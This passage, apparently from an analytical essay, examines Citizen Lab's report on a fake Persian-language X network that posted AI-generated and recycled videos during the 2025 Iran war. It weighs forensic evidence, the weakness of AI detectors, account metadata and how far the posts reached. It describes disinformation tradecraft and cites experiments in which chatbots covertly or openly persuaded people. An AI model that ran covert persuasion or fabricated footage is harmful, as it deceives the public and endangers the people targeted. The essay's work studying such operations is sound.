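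The other two videos combined sound and pictures from different sources. In @Sepideh7895's video of 20 June, the picture loops several times while the sound continues. The sound appears to be a shortened, processed copy of the audio from the VOA Farsi video. In @feridounazari's video from the same evening, the chanting cuts out at nine seconds, a voice speaks in the background at ten, and the chanting starts again at twelve.

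Anyone can repeat these comparisons by playing the videos side by side, with no guesswork about AI. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which draws on the experience of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, likewise reports that in many cases a fake is straightforward to rebut when fact-checkers can find the authentic video behind it.

Fittarelli and colleagues could not verify the original recordings. If the recordings are genuine, some Iranians were shouting "Death to Khamenei" days before the network told them to, and the operators were exaggerating a real protest.

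The researchers have weaker evidence for the origin of the remaining chanting videos. They found no copies posted elsewhere and conclude that the operators probably created them. But people in Iran were sending footage through private messages during the internet shutdown, where no search would find it, and the operators often took other people's recordings. The videos seem at least as likely to have come from a source the researchers did not identify.

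### The Borhan Street dispute

Analysts who judge a video by its visible flaws can also mistake a real recording for a fake. This may have happened with the video of the strike on Borhan Street, over which WITNESS's experts disagreed with BBC Verify and Hany Farid.

Alimardani and Gregory say that Iranian state media circulated the clip on 15 June, the day of the strike. But what seems to be the same footage came out on 3 July, when state television aired it, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025). The footage shows two explosions about a second apart near Tajrish Square, the second of which throws cars into the air.

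BBC Persian (2025) confirmed on 4 July that the footage was genuine, after comparing it with images taken just after the attack and during repairs days later. Sinaiee (2025) reports in *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* that Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking site, also judged the clip genuine after comparing it with other images of the area. Sinaiee was writing for Iran International, an opposition broadcaster with no interest in defending Iranian state television.

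This comparison is good evidence but not proof. By July, pictures of the damage had been public for more than two weeks, so a forger could have made a video to match them, as someone made the Evin clip from an old photograph of the gate. Still, the footage is more likely real than not. If it is the clip that WITNESS examined, the specialists who took its physical inconsistencies as signs of AI were probably wrong, and so were some of the detectors.

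Wojciak and anlen (2025) write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that the clip was a recording of security footage playing on a monitor. This helps to explain the mistake, because refilming a screen removes the metadata and, like compression, hides traces of AI. Many detectors also look mainly for faces, so they are of little use on a video of an explosion.

@Sepideh7895's chanting video also looks as if someone filmed it from a screen. After Borhan Street, that alone is not a reliable sign of forgery, but the looping picture and borrowed sound are still hard to explain innocently. The deformed body in the bank queue and the moving wall are closer to the evidence that misled people over Borhan Street.

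Full Fact asked Farid and another expert about a clip of a uniformed man running across a room before an explosion, and both thought it was probably real. The second expert thought so because the clip lacked the unnatural motion typical of AI footage, which is easier to spot when there is a person in the picture.

### How much a detector's verdict is worth

Fittarelli and colleagues also used online detectors, including Hive and Image Whisperer, but did not publish the scores. Hive's scores are percentages. In June 2026, for example, it rated a video of Iranian soldiers firing at an American helicopter as 99.4% AI-generated, according to The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter* (2026).

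Recent tests suggest that detectors are often wrong about this kind of footage, however confident such scores look. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, including wartime scenes, after imitating the compression caused by reposting. With each detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of real videos, the best one caught 14% of the fakes, and 16 of the 18 caught 4% or less.

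If an analyst ran the best of these detectors on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real videos, it would flag 141 of the fakes and 10 of the real ones, so 93% of the flagged videos would be fake. But it would pass the other 859 fakes and 990 real videos, so 46% of the videos it passed would be fake, only slightly below the 50% in the full set. A positive result would therefore be useful evidence that a PRISONBREAK clip is fake, but a negative result would be very weak evidence that it is real. If a detector catches only 1% of fakes, even a video it flags is as likely to be real as fake.

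People did badly too. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of the clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who were right about 55% of the time and mistook roughly a third of the real clips for AI. The specialists did no better than the students.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the Evin case. The researchers had nine generators continue the first frames of real crisis videos, producing 16,056 fakes. Detectors in one group caught 46% of the fakes on average, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media.

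These results do not apply directly to Citizen Lab's work. Liu and colleagues tested only detectors that outsiders can run themselves, and they did not test Hive. The viewers in their study judged each clip on its own, while Fittarelli and colleagues could compare a suspect video with other posts and with photographs of the people in it. Some of the fakes in the study also came from generators newer than any the operators could have used in June 2025, when visible mistakes were more common.

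Still pictures such as the ambulance images pose a similar problem. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) cites research in which off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult tests, so more than three in ten of the pictures they flagged as AI-generated were not.

AI detectors are unsuited to checking the recycled footage. Alimardani and Gregory point out that they may miss manual edits and do not identify real video with a false caption. They can also flag video as AI because of harmless changes. Wojciak and anlen describe a video from a Georgian court case against protesters that a detector flagged as AI because it contained blurred areas and a red circle. A detector could have wrongly flagged the cropped and recoloured chanting videos in the same way, even if the people in the originals really were chanting.

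The least certain items are the clips of 13 June. Fittarelli and colleagues say in their main text that they could not verify any of them and that some were possibly AI-generated, but a later caption calls at least nine of them "likely" AI-generated. Some supposedly show military vehicles exploding, and detectors handle explosions especially badly. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) describes research by Sarah Barrington and Farid in which even strong forensic systems struggled to tell real explosions from generated ones. Tools trained only on explosions, combined with physical models of blasts, did much better. Fittarelli and colleagues do not report using such tools or describe a flaw in any of the nine clips, so "possibly" is the safer word.

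## What the account data show about the operators

The operators also left evidence in the accounts, such as joining dates, email addresses, posting hours and the software they used. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude from this evidence, with high confidence, that the accounts were fake and that a professional team ran them together. The same evidence is much weaker on who employed the team.

### How 37 accounts became 53

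The 37 accounts that Darren Linvill's team at Clemson first noticed had five things in common:

- They were active during the same hours of the day.
- Their users posted through X's website, which is less common than posting from the phone apps.
- They had stolen profile pictures that did not identify the person shown, and biographies without personal details.
- They carried the same content, including identical strings of hashtags.
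- All of them dated from 2023, and almost all stayed silent until January 2025.

Fittarelli and colleagues describe the start of the investigation in two ways. They write in their methods that Linvill's team detected the network and referred it to Citizen Lab, but when discussing the Evin bombing, they say the first clue was some X accounts interacting with the fake video. Both can be true if the video led Linvill's team to @KarNiloufar and then to the accounts around it. The Clemson University Media Forensics Hub lists no report from 2025, so Citizen Lab's short description of how the network was found may be the only published one.

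The final list has 53 accounts, and the researchers do not fully explain how they found the other 16. They compared hashtags, shared links and posting times, and used software that maps the relationships between accounts. They don't say which of the five features a new account had to share, or how many candidates they rejected.

Linvill's team picked accounts using five criteria, which included dating from 2023, posting at the same hours and posting from the website. The selected accounts were bound to show these features, so the later percentages for age, hours and software do not further confirm that the accounts were connected. It is still very unlikely that 37 strangers would meet all five criteria. The best independent check is the email addresses, which were not among the criteria.

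### The shared email domain

About half of the accounts, including @KarNiloufar, had email addresses that appear to share a domain. Outsiders can see the domain only in masked form, as `b********.***`. Gmail, Outlook and Hotmail don't fit this pattern, and btinternet.com, a popular British domain, is one letter too long. Fittarelli and colleagues could not identify the domain and suggest that it is obscure or privately owned.

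Even if one X user in a hundred had an address at this domain, a random set of 53 accounts would usually include one or none, rather than about 26. The researchers may have used the domain to find some of the 16 later accounts, but even if they found all 16 that way, about ten of the original 37 would still share it.

The match is not certain, because two different nine-letter domains beginning with "b" would look identical behind the mask. The domain might also belong to someone other than the operators, such as a dealer who registered a batch of X accounts with addresses at that domain and then sold them. The addresses would then lead investigators to the dealer.

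### Two years of near silence

Whoever registered the accounts did so in batches. According to the appendix, 23 of the 53 accounts joined in August 2023, nine in September, nine in April, and none in July, October or November. Fittarelli and colleagues do not mention that two handles, persiancat4587 and vafa4587, end in the same four digits. This is only a weak sign that one person created both, because 4, 5, 8 and 7 form a square on a numeric keypad and two people could easily pick the same pattern.

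Only about 0.5% of the network's posts date from before 2025, and all of those were reposts of other people's material. Regular activity began on 19 January 2025, nearly five months before the war. (Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025) puts the start in early 2024, a year too soon.)

Unconnected people do not usually open accounts in the same year, leave them unused, and all start posting in the same month. But the joining dates don't prove that anyone was planning a campaign against Iran in 2023. Older accounts look more trustworthy than new ones, so the operators may have prepared these in 2023 for later use, or bought them shortly before January 2025 from somebody who had opened them for resale.

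### Office hours in Tehran or Tel Aviv

The researchers counted the network's posts in each hour of the day. This table converts the main changes in activity to local time:

| Activity | UTC | Tehran (UTC+3:30) | Israel in summer (UTC+3) | Israel in winter (UTC+2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to rise | 06:00 | 09:30 | 09:00 | 08:00 |
| Rises sharply | 07:00 | 10:30 | 10:00 | 09:00 |
| Starts to fall | 15:00 | 18:30 | 18:00 | 17:00 |
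| Becomes minimal | 21:00 | 00:30 | 00:00 | 23:00 |

In summer, only half an hour separates Israeli and Iranian time. Fittarelli and colleagues consider the posting pattern a better match for UTC+3 than for Tehran time, but this assumes that people start work at 9:00 rather than 9:30. A chart that groups posts by the hour is too coarse to support a half-hour distinction. UTC+3 also covers most of the Middle East, Eastern Europe and parts of East Africa.

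The accounts were active during Israeli working hours, as Ynet's *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution* and IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* report, but they were just as active during Iranian working hours. The pattern does count against operators working an ordinary office day in Washington, where 07:00 to 15:00 UTC is 3 a.m. to 11 a.m. in summer.

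People pretending to live in Tehran would also have had a reason to keep Tehran hours wherever they were. They could change their schedule to fit the story. They posted the chanting videos of 20 to 23 June at around 9 p.m. Tehran time, more than two hours after their activity normally started to fall.

The accounts' activity dropped in the early evening, when people with jobs have time for social media. This is a better sign of paid work than the contrast Fittarelli and colleagues draw between the office-hours pattern and a genuine community whose members post "at random times of the day". Real users don't post at random, because they sleep at night and many of them have jobs. Judging how unusual the evening drop is would require the same chart for ordinary Persian-language accounts, which the researchers do not provide.

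Comparing posts from before and after the spring clock change could have distinguished Israel from Iran more clearly. Israel moved its clocks forward on 28 March 2025, while Iran no longer changes its clocks. If staff in Israel kept the same office hours, their posts would have started an hour earlier in UTC from that date, while posts from staff in Iran would not have shifted. The published chart combines both periods. Its two-step rise, at 06:00 and 07:00 UTC, fits Israeli staff who started at nine all year, but a slow start to the morning anywhere in the region would look the same.

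Much of Eastern Europe changes its clocks within days of Israel, so the days of the week on which the accounts posted could also help show where the operators worked. Israel's working week runs from Sunday to Thursday, Friday is the main day of rest in Iran, and most European offices close on Saturday and Sunday. The researchers had the dates of the posts but published no breakdown by weekday.

### Desktop software and borrowed faces

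At least 75% of the posts came through X's website. X includes the name of the software used to publish each post in the post's data, and anyone can see it with a browser's developer tools. For @KarNiloufar's fake Evin video, that name is "Twitter Web App".

The accounts posted mainly through X's website, though Fittarelli and colleagues go too far in calling its use "almost exclusive", since up to a quarter of the posts may have come from elsewhere. Most people use X on their phones, but an employee running several accounts would find a desktop computer easier. Posting through the website also fits badly with the personas' stories, because somebody who has just filmed the neighbours chanting has presumably used a phone and would normally post from it too. However, a phone's browser can also open the website.

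The profile photos are weaker evidence. In 30 of the 53, the face is partly or completely hidden. The researchers found two of the pictures on stock-photo sites and a large majority on Pinterest, a picture-sharing site. But a real Iranian who calls for the supreme leader's death also has good reason to hide their identity, so the photos are useful evidence only in combination with the other signs.

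Dawn and L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* both summarise an Israeli newspaper investigation and mention AI-generated profile photos. Fittarelli and colleagues report none, and the two examples they show are a stock photograph and a picture shared many times on Pinterest.

### The personas

The personas had mostly Persian names and wrote in Persian, but they had little backstory. The operators added personal details, such as an unpaid salary or an explosion heard from home, only when a post needed them. Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025) quotes its lead author, Alberto Fittarelli, calling the campaign "completely artificial, completely synthetic".

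Iranian operators have often put more work into their accounts. Linvill told PolitiFact that they create accounts by hand, work their way into particular online communities and use the influence they gain over time. The PRISONBREAK operators had more than a year to do the same but did little except repost.

Besides a name and a picture, @KarNiloufar had a biography that linked to what seems to be a Telegram group for women, at the address Womens1404. The number is probably a year in the Iranian calendar. The year 1404 began in March 2025, so the operators would have named the group shortly before regular posting started or after it had begun.

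IBTimes UK, drawing on the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker, describes a similar case in which the operators of one account posed as an Iranian woman and ran an Instagram page and a Telegram group that invited women to "share your story in a safe space". IBTimes UK does not name the account and places it in a separate campaign. It could be @KarNiloufar, although Citizen Lab lists no Instagram page for that persona. Unlike the fake videos, the invitation put women who accepted it at risk, because they would have given their stories, and perhaps enough information to identify them, to strangers who had lied about who they were.

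### @TelAviv_Tehran and its AI reporter

Fittarelli and colleagues also examined @TelAviv_Tehran, an account they did not count as part of the network. It joined X in May 2025 and has an Instagram page under the same name. Its videos feature Sarina, supposedly a reporter from Iran, and its owners say openly that she is AI-generated. They use her to mock Iran's leaders, promote friendship between Israelis and Iranians, and call for an uprising. Some other clips show an animated Khamenei in hiding or in prison.

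The researchers list five videos that appeared both on @TelAviv_Tehran and on a PRISONBREAK account. They don't give the intervals between the posts, but the post IDs do:

| Video | PRISONBREAK account | Earlier of the two posts | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evin gate, 23 June | @KarNiloufar | PRISONBREAK | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| *Downfall* parody, 24 June | @NPiruzi | PRISONBREAK | 13 minutes |
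| Protests and executions, 25 June | @Nedakkkhal | @TelAviv_Tehran | 6 minutes |
| Madrid billboard, 13–14 August | @KarNiloufar | @TelAviv_Tehran | 18 hours 32 minutes |
| Protest song, 17–20 August | @hamidshahr6 | @TelAviv_Tehran | 3 days 5 hours |

The Evin video is weak evidence here because news sites around the world already had it when @TelAviv_Tehran posted it. The interval for the song is misleading because other PRISONBREAK accounts had shared it on 14 August, almost three days before @TelAviv_Tehran did.

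The videos of 24 and 25 June are better evidence. Each appeared on PRISONBREAK and @TelAviv_Tehran accounts within minutes, with a PRISONBREAK account first on one day and @TelAviv_Tehran first on the next, so neither side was simply copying the other. Both could have taken the clips from a third source, such as a Telegram channel, and Fittarelli and colleagues do not report searching for earlier copies. They note that the captions on the two billboard posts have similar wording. A common source would explain this only if the caption came with the video.

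On the day of the Evin strike, @TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-generated video of the prison on fire 3 minutes and 19 seconds after @KarNiloufar's fake. The short gap suggests close coordination but doesn't prove it. A PRISONBREAK account had announced an explosion at Evin 16 minutes earlier, and somebody who already made AI videos every week could have reacted to the news in that time.

Finally, accounts that seem to sell reposts shared posts from both @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK. One @TelAviv_Tehran post had 163 reposts, and X showed the researchers 83 of the accounts responsible. They judged that 70 of these sold engagement, and all 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

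An overlap of 70 out of 70 shows a connection, but it is better evidence of a common supplier than of a common owner. If a firm promotes all its customers with the same accounts, any two customers will show a complete overlap. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to check how many unrelated customers the 70 accounts also promoted, and they don't report doing so. The one account they name, @Cryptogran51861, has a handle that suggests cryptocurrency rather than Iranian politics, which hints that there were other customers. They also give figures for only one post and don't say how they decided that an account was purchased.

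@TelAviv_Tehran also differs from the network. It seems to use a Gmail address, and its posting habits only partly match the network's. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude with medium confidence that the account and the network were in "at least partial" coordination, which seems about right given the videos they shared. Even if the link were certain, it would not show that a government was involved, because a private supporter of Israel could run an account like this.

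Some later summaries overstate the finding. L'Orient Today reports that all the fake accounts were linked to @TelAviv_Tehran, but the five shared videos involve only four of the 53 accounts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, applies the phrase "medium confidence" to Israeli involvement, but the researchers used it for the connection between the network and @TelAviv_Tehran.

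### Two accounts that don't match the list

The appendix lists @NPiruzi as joining in February 2025, while every other joining date in it is in 2023. This may be a typo for February 2023, when @KarNiloufar and one other account joined. If the date is right, the operators were still adding accounts after regular posting had begun, and one of the two closely timed links to @TelAviv_Tehran depends on the newest account in the network.

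The other discrepancy is that @nnikafaz43 is not on the list, although its activity fits the network's. On 23 June, @Eldenminareza, which is on the list, posted a recycled chanting video three minutes and 37 seconds after @nnikafaz43 posted a different one. The researchers may have left the account out by mistake, in which case the network had at least 54 accounts. X users can also change their handles, so it may be on the list under another name.

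Neither problem weakens the case for coordination much. They matter more for recalculating the percentages, because the published list may not exactly match the accounts used to calculate them.

### What could identify the operators

A team working for a government, a contractor or a wealthy exile group could have produced these patterns, and its office could have been in Israel or in several other countries. X is in a much better position to tell which of these is true, because it has the full email addresses and probably records of the internet connections the operators used.

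X began showing where accounts are based after Citizen Lab published its report, so Citizen Lab could not check the PRISONBREAK accounts this way. It is unclear whether anybody has done so since. BBC Verify used the location data on the Iranian network that Linvill's hub exposed in March 2026, and the results suggested that its operators were in Iran, according to Legal Insurrection's *Clemson Researchers Uncover Social Media Campaign to Spread Iranian Regime Propaganda*.

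The operators could have used a VPN, which routes a connection through another country, so a label placing the accounts in Iran or Europe would be weak evidence of where they worked. A label placing the accounts in Israel would be much stronger evidence, because people posing as Iranians had no reason to fake that location.

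## How many people the operation reached, and whether it moved them

Whoever the operators were, they struggled to find an audience. Fittarelli and colleagues call organic engagement with the network's posts limited, though some posts had tens of thousands of views. They give figures for only a few items:

| Item | Audience |
|---|---|
| Most calls to go to Evin and free the prisoners, 23 June | Very few views, almost no organic engagement |
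| @KarNiloufar's second Evin video, with the same appeal | 46,000 views, more than 3,500 likes |
| Balcony chanting videos, 20–22 June | 20,000 to 60,000 views per post |
| Fake protest song on YouTube, August | 466 views |

The 46,000 views were of the edited video that @KarNiloufar posted about an hour after the fake video of the prison gate. Some news stories attribute them to the gate video, for which Fittarelli and colleagues give no view count.

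The chanting videos did far better than the network's usual posts. Nine videos with 20,000 to 60,000 views each would total 180,000 to 540,000 views. Iran has about 90 million people, so even if every view had come from a different person inside the country, the videos would have reached at most 0.6% of the population.

### How the operators looked for viewers

The operators posted in X Communities whose members already opposed the Iranian government, so they could mainly hope to get those members to act or to share the posts. For example, @moharezjavan shared one of @KarNiloufar's Evin videos with the Iranian Youth Union, which had 6,700 members.

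They also used a Persian-language "Follow Back" Community, whose 17,600 members promise to follow one another. People join such a group to gain followers, so many of them may have had no interest in a post about wartime hardship.

The operators posted the song's YouTube link in Communities with more than 15,000 members, but the video had only 466 views when the researchers checked, so at most about 3% of the members watched it on YouTube. But some accounts also posted the song directly on X, where views did not add to the YouTube count.

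Nearly all the accounts reposted one another's material. This made posts look more popular, but it brought in new viewers only if the accounts had real followers. Fittarelli and colleagues do not give follower numbers. The operators also tagged Persian-language broadcasters based abroad, including BBC Persian, VOA Farsi, Iran International and Manoto. The researchers do not describe any broadcaster picking up a video because of a tag.

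The operators may have paid for promotion. The main evidence is that 70 accounts that appear to sell reposts also promoted @TelAviv_Tehran. Fittarelli and colleagues do not estimate how much of the network's own engagement came from such accounts.

### Why the view counts are a poor guide

X adds to a post's view count each time the post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person can be counted several times. Accounts that sell reposts can therefore raise the count even if few real people see the post. Purchased reposts can also attract real viewers, because X shows posts with high engagement to more people, and the count does not distinguish their views from those of the accounts selling reposts.

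The second Evin video had about one like for every 13 views. Either enthusiastic opponents of the government or purchased likes could have produced that ratio. Outsiders can't check which, because since 2024 X has let only a post's author see who liked it.

One chanting post of 22 June, by contrast, got more than 25,000 views but little engagement. Somebody may have bought the views, or real people may have scrolled past. But engaging with such a post was risky in Iran, so low engagement is weak evidence that no Iranians were watching.

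Comparing the network with ordinary Persian-language accounts would not entirely solve the problem. *Opinion Manipulation on Farsi Twitter* (2022), a study of more than a million tweets from 2019 and early 2020, describes many actors regularly using bots and other fake accounts. Some of the engagement with ordinary accounts would therefore be fake too.

A better measure would trace who passed each post to whom and how many of those people had no connection to the network. Researchers rarely do this. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that they have focused on detecting coordinated accounts and have largely left open how much those accounts influence the spread of information, partly because the data are hard to get.

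The published counts also date from weeks or months after the posts, so some of the views may have come from journalists and researchers who looked up @KarNiloufar after the gate video became notorious.

### Who in Iran could have seen the posts

Iran has blocked X for years, so people there need a VPN or another circumvention tool to open it. During the war, most of them also had no connection to the outside world for several days. The times below come from *Shutdown season*, Belson's summary of outages observed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company.

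| Tehran time | Iran's connection to the global internet | What the network was posting |
|---|---|---|
| 13–17 June | Cut-offs lasting hours on some networks | Scenes of chaos, bank queues, a forged BBC article |
| 18 June, 16:20, to 21 June, 05:30 | Almost no traffic | The first balcony appeal and chanting videos |
| 21 June, 05:30, to 25 June, 08:30 | Partial recovery, well below normal | More chanting, the Evin videos, calls to march |
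| From 25 June, 08:30 | Expected levels | Khamenei in an ambulance, forged BBC videos, later water shortages |

During the war, the posts about banks had the best chance of reaching Iranians and the balcony campaign had the worst. Its appeal of 20 June went out more than ten hours before internet traffic began to recover. International traffic had fallen by about 90%, according to Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), and what was left probably served mainly the state's essential needs. The network's most-viewed series therefore began when very few Iranians could see it. Most of the early views must have come from abroad or from accounts paid to promote the posts, unless people in Iran watched the videos days later.

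Some people did stay online. Psiphon, a tool for getting around internet blocks, connected nearly 1.5 million Iranians at the height of the shutdown, about a third of its usual number. But their connections were often very slow. Data use per device on Lantern, a similar tool, fell 96%, from 0.24 gigabytes on 12 June to 0.01 on 20 June. Miaan Group concludes that slow connections often made these tools useless for anything beyond basic text. Written appeals could therefore have reached people who were unable to load videos.

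Anyone without a working VPN before the war would also have struggled to install one in time to read about Evin. The authorities blocked the text messages that foreign services send to confirm a new login, and Google's app store was inaccessible.

On 23 June, Iran was partly back online. Two mainly fixed-line networks, TCI and Rasana, had led the recovery two days earlier, while the big mobile operators, Irancell and MCI, came back later. Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* describes a similarly uneven recovery, based on tests of whether outsiders could reach services hosted in Iran. Neither Belson nor Miaan Group gives a traffic percentage for 23 June.

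Israel National News slightly overstated the shutdown when it reported that mobile internet, which most Iranians use, stayed "completely cut off" until 11:45 p.m. on what must have been 24 June. Miaan Group reproduces the results of a 23 June test on MCI's network in which WhatsApp's servers could not complete a secure connection. The test failed because of interference with WhatsApp, which suggests that MCI was carrying some foreign traffic. The WhatsApp video that WITNESS received that day also shows that some messages were getting through.

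Still, people already on the streets of Tehran when the calls to march began at 12:36 would usually have needed a mobile connection to see them. Most people close enough to walk to Evin probably could not have read the posts in time.

### What happened at the prison

No published account describes a crowd trying to free the inmates. IranWire's *Families forced into silence over Evin Prison strike deaths in Iran* reports that the authorities quickly blocked the roads to Evin and that plainclothes officers stopped prisoners' relatives from gathering there. Those relatives had a much stronger reason to go than a stranger's post could provide.

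The security forces emptied the prison at gunpoint. Two political prisoners in Ward 4 said that at about 5 p.m. officers gave inmates ten minutes to move and threatened to shoot anyone who stayed. Human Rights Watch collected accounts that guards shackled men in pairs and that transfers took more than ten hours, with prisoners waiting in lines or buses as that night's air strikes began. Women remained locked in their ward without water or phones until the next morning.

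Newsday reported the judiciary's count of 75 escaped prisoners. In July, 27 were still at large, and the other 48 had been caught or had returned voluntarily. The judiciary described the escapees as minor offenders, though it had an interest in hiding the escape of any well-known dissident. Nobody has shown that people from outside helped the prisoners get away, and the bomb damage is enough to explain how they escaped.

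Ynet's *Iran says 5 inmates at Evin prison were killed in Israel's airstrike* states that Israel attacked the prison to encourage political prisoners to escape. If that was the aim, the judiciary's figures suggest that the airstrike achieved little more than the operation's posts did.

### Whether such operations persuade people

Reaching people would not have been enough to make them act. The closest precedent is probably Russia's use of fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites a study by Eady and colleagues that found that exposure to that campaign had no discernible effect on people's attitudes or behaviour. The 2026 paper's own research, on Chinese influence on TikTok, found that state media made viewers feel less warmly towards China, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

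AI may have changed the cost of such campaigns more than their persuasive power. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found in a survey experiment on Americans that articles from the language model GPT-3 could be as persuasive as real foreign propaganda when a person edited the instructions or chose the best results. *Generative propaganda* examined a working propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site adopted AI, it published more disinformation, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

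Conversations with AI can have larger effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for human partners. But participants in such experiments have agreed to pay attention, and the PRISONBREAK operators could not count on that from their audience.

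Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot and had registered voters in three US states use it for a month. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

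The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, that was equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point for the covert arguments and 21 for the open conversation. The gap was partly because the covert arguments often didn't come up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

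Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% who saw them, the average effect on those people was about 0.06 standard deviations, still a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

PRISONBREAK, however, was asking people to act, and many of its likely readers already hated the government. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is therefore a better comparison. It reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with talking to an AI about something neutral.

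The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A campaign could therefore get people to act without changing their opinions, so posting in anti-government Communities makes more sense than it first appears. But signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and carries almost no risk. The operators were asking Iranians to walk to a prison that Israel had just bombed, on the word of an account they had no reason to trust, and a post is much less engaging than a conversation. These experiments give little reason to expect many would have gone.

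### Failure in Iran, success abroad

The operation failed to start a revolt in June 2025. This is weak evidence about how persuasive the posts were, because much better propaganda would probably also have failed given the blackout, the roadblocks and fear of more bombs. The economic crisis was a more obvious cause of the protests the following winter.

The operators may have cared more about Iranians abroad, who could open X freely and might pass messages to relatives. They tagged broadcasters in London and Washington, which fits this aim, although those stations also broadcast to Iran. Yet only people in Iran could follow the instructions to empty their bank accounts or shout from their balconies. The blackout affected who saw the posts but is poor evidence of whom the operators wanted to reach. Still, they could have foreseen it, because Iran had cut off the internet in 2019 and restricted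 mobile access during the 2022 protests. A separate Israeli-linked campaign for Reza Pahlavi reportedly reached larger audiences.

The gate video almost certainly reached far more people than anything else the network posted, because Gideon Sa'ar and major news organisations showed it to people who had never heard of @KarNiloufar. Most of those viewers lived outside Iran and could not have joined an uprising. The clean blast may have made the attack seem more acceptable to them, but nobody has published a survey that tests this. The bombing would have been major news anyway, so the video could have changed opinion only to the extent that it affected viewers differently from the genuine footage editors would otherwise have used.

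## Reporting on parallel Israeli campaigns in Persian

The Israeli newspaper Haaretz and its business paper TheMarker published an investigation into other fake Persian-language accounts. The Greek newspaper To Vima dates it to 3 October 2025, one day after Citizen Lab's report. Unlike Fittarelli and colleagues, the journalists had sources with inside knowledge of the project they investigated. The sources said a team in Israel was promoting Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah, as the country's next ruler. This campaign was separate from PRISONBREAK, although many later reports treat the two as one.

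### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

Pahlavi lives in exile in the United States. In early 2023 he visited Israel as the guest of Gila Gamliel, then the intelligence minister and a member of Netanyahu's Likud party. When reporters asked how people had responded to the visit, he told them to look at social media. "The answer is right before your eyes," he said, according to Dawn. Dawn does not say whether the fake accounts were active by then.

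Haaretz and TheMarker relied on five sources with direct knowledge of the project, according to IBTimes UK. The organisers recruited native Persian speakers to run accounts on X and Instagram in the names of invented Iranians, and staff used AI tools to write messages and produce other content. Some of those involved felt pressure to promote Gamliel as well as Pahlavi, Dawn reports.

The sources are less clear about the money. Dawn reports that a private entity supported by the Israeli government paid for the campaign. L'Orient Today describes a private contractor independent of the state but supported by it. IBTimes UK reports that one source called the campaign "indirectly funded" with government money. A ministry could have paid a contractor to promote Pahlavi, or an organisation could have received public money for other work and run the campaign on its own initiative. The government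 would bear much more responsibility in the first case. None of the three outlets names the organisation, the ministry or the sum. The pressure to promote Gamliel suggests that somebody close to her had a say in the work, but a contractor might also have pressured its staff to win her favour.

The best-known video associated with the campaign is "Next Year in a Free Tehran", which Gamliel posted under her own name when she was minister of innovation, science and technology. The title adapts "Next year in Jerusalem", which is said at the end of the Passover meal. Israel National News describes AI-generated scenes of Netanyahu and his wife walking arm in arm down a Tehran street, followed by similar shots of Gamliel and Pahlavi with their spouses. The video ends with the Israeli flag beside the flag of imperial Iran.

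Gamliel posted this openly, and viewers were unlikely to mistake it for a recording. If there was any deception, it was in the apparent size of the audience. IBTimes UK reports millions of views, and Dawn describes the exposure as massive but probably inorganic.

*Manufacturing opposition* (Zain and Mahmoud, 2026) summarises why Haaretz was suspicious of the support for Gamliel's posts. Hundreds of accounts promoted them, mostly within minutes of publication, and the posts did not attract similar attention on other platforms. Many of the accounts were created during the 2022 protests or later. The early burst is the strongest of these signs, because genuine readers find a post over hours or days. The creation dates are weaker evidence, since the protests also gave real Iranians a reason to join.

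Zain and Mahmoud also write that the accounts were believed to operate from inside Iran. That is hard to reconcile with a team in Israel, unless they mean the accounts' claimed location.

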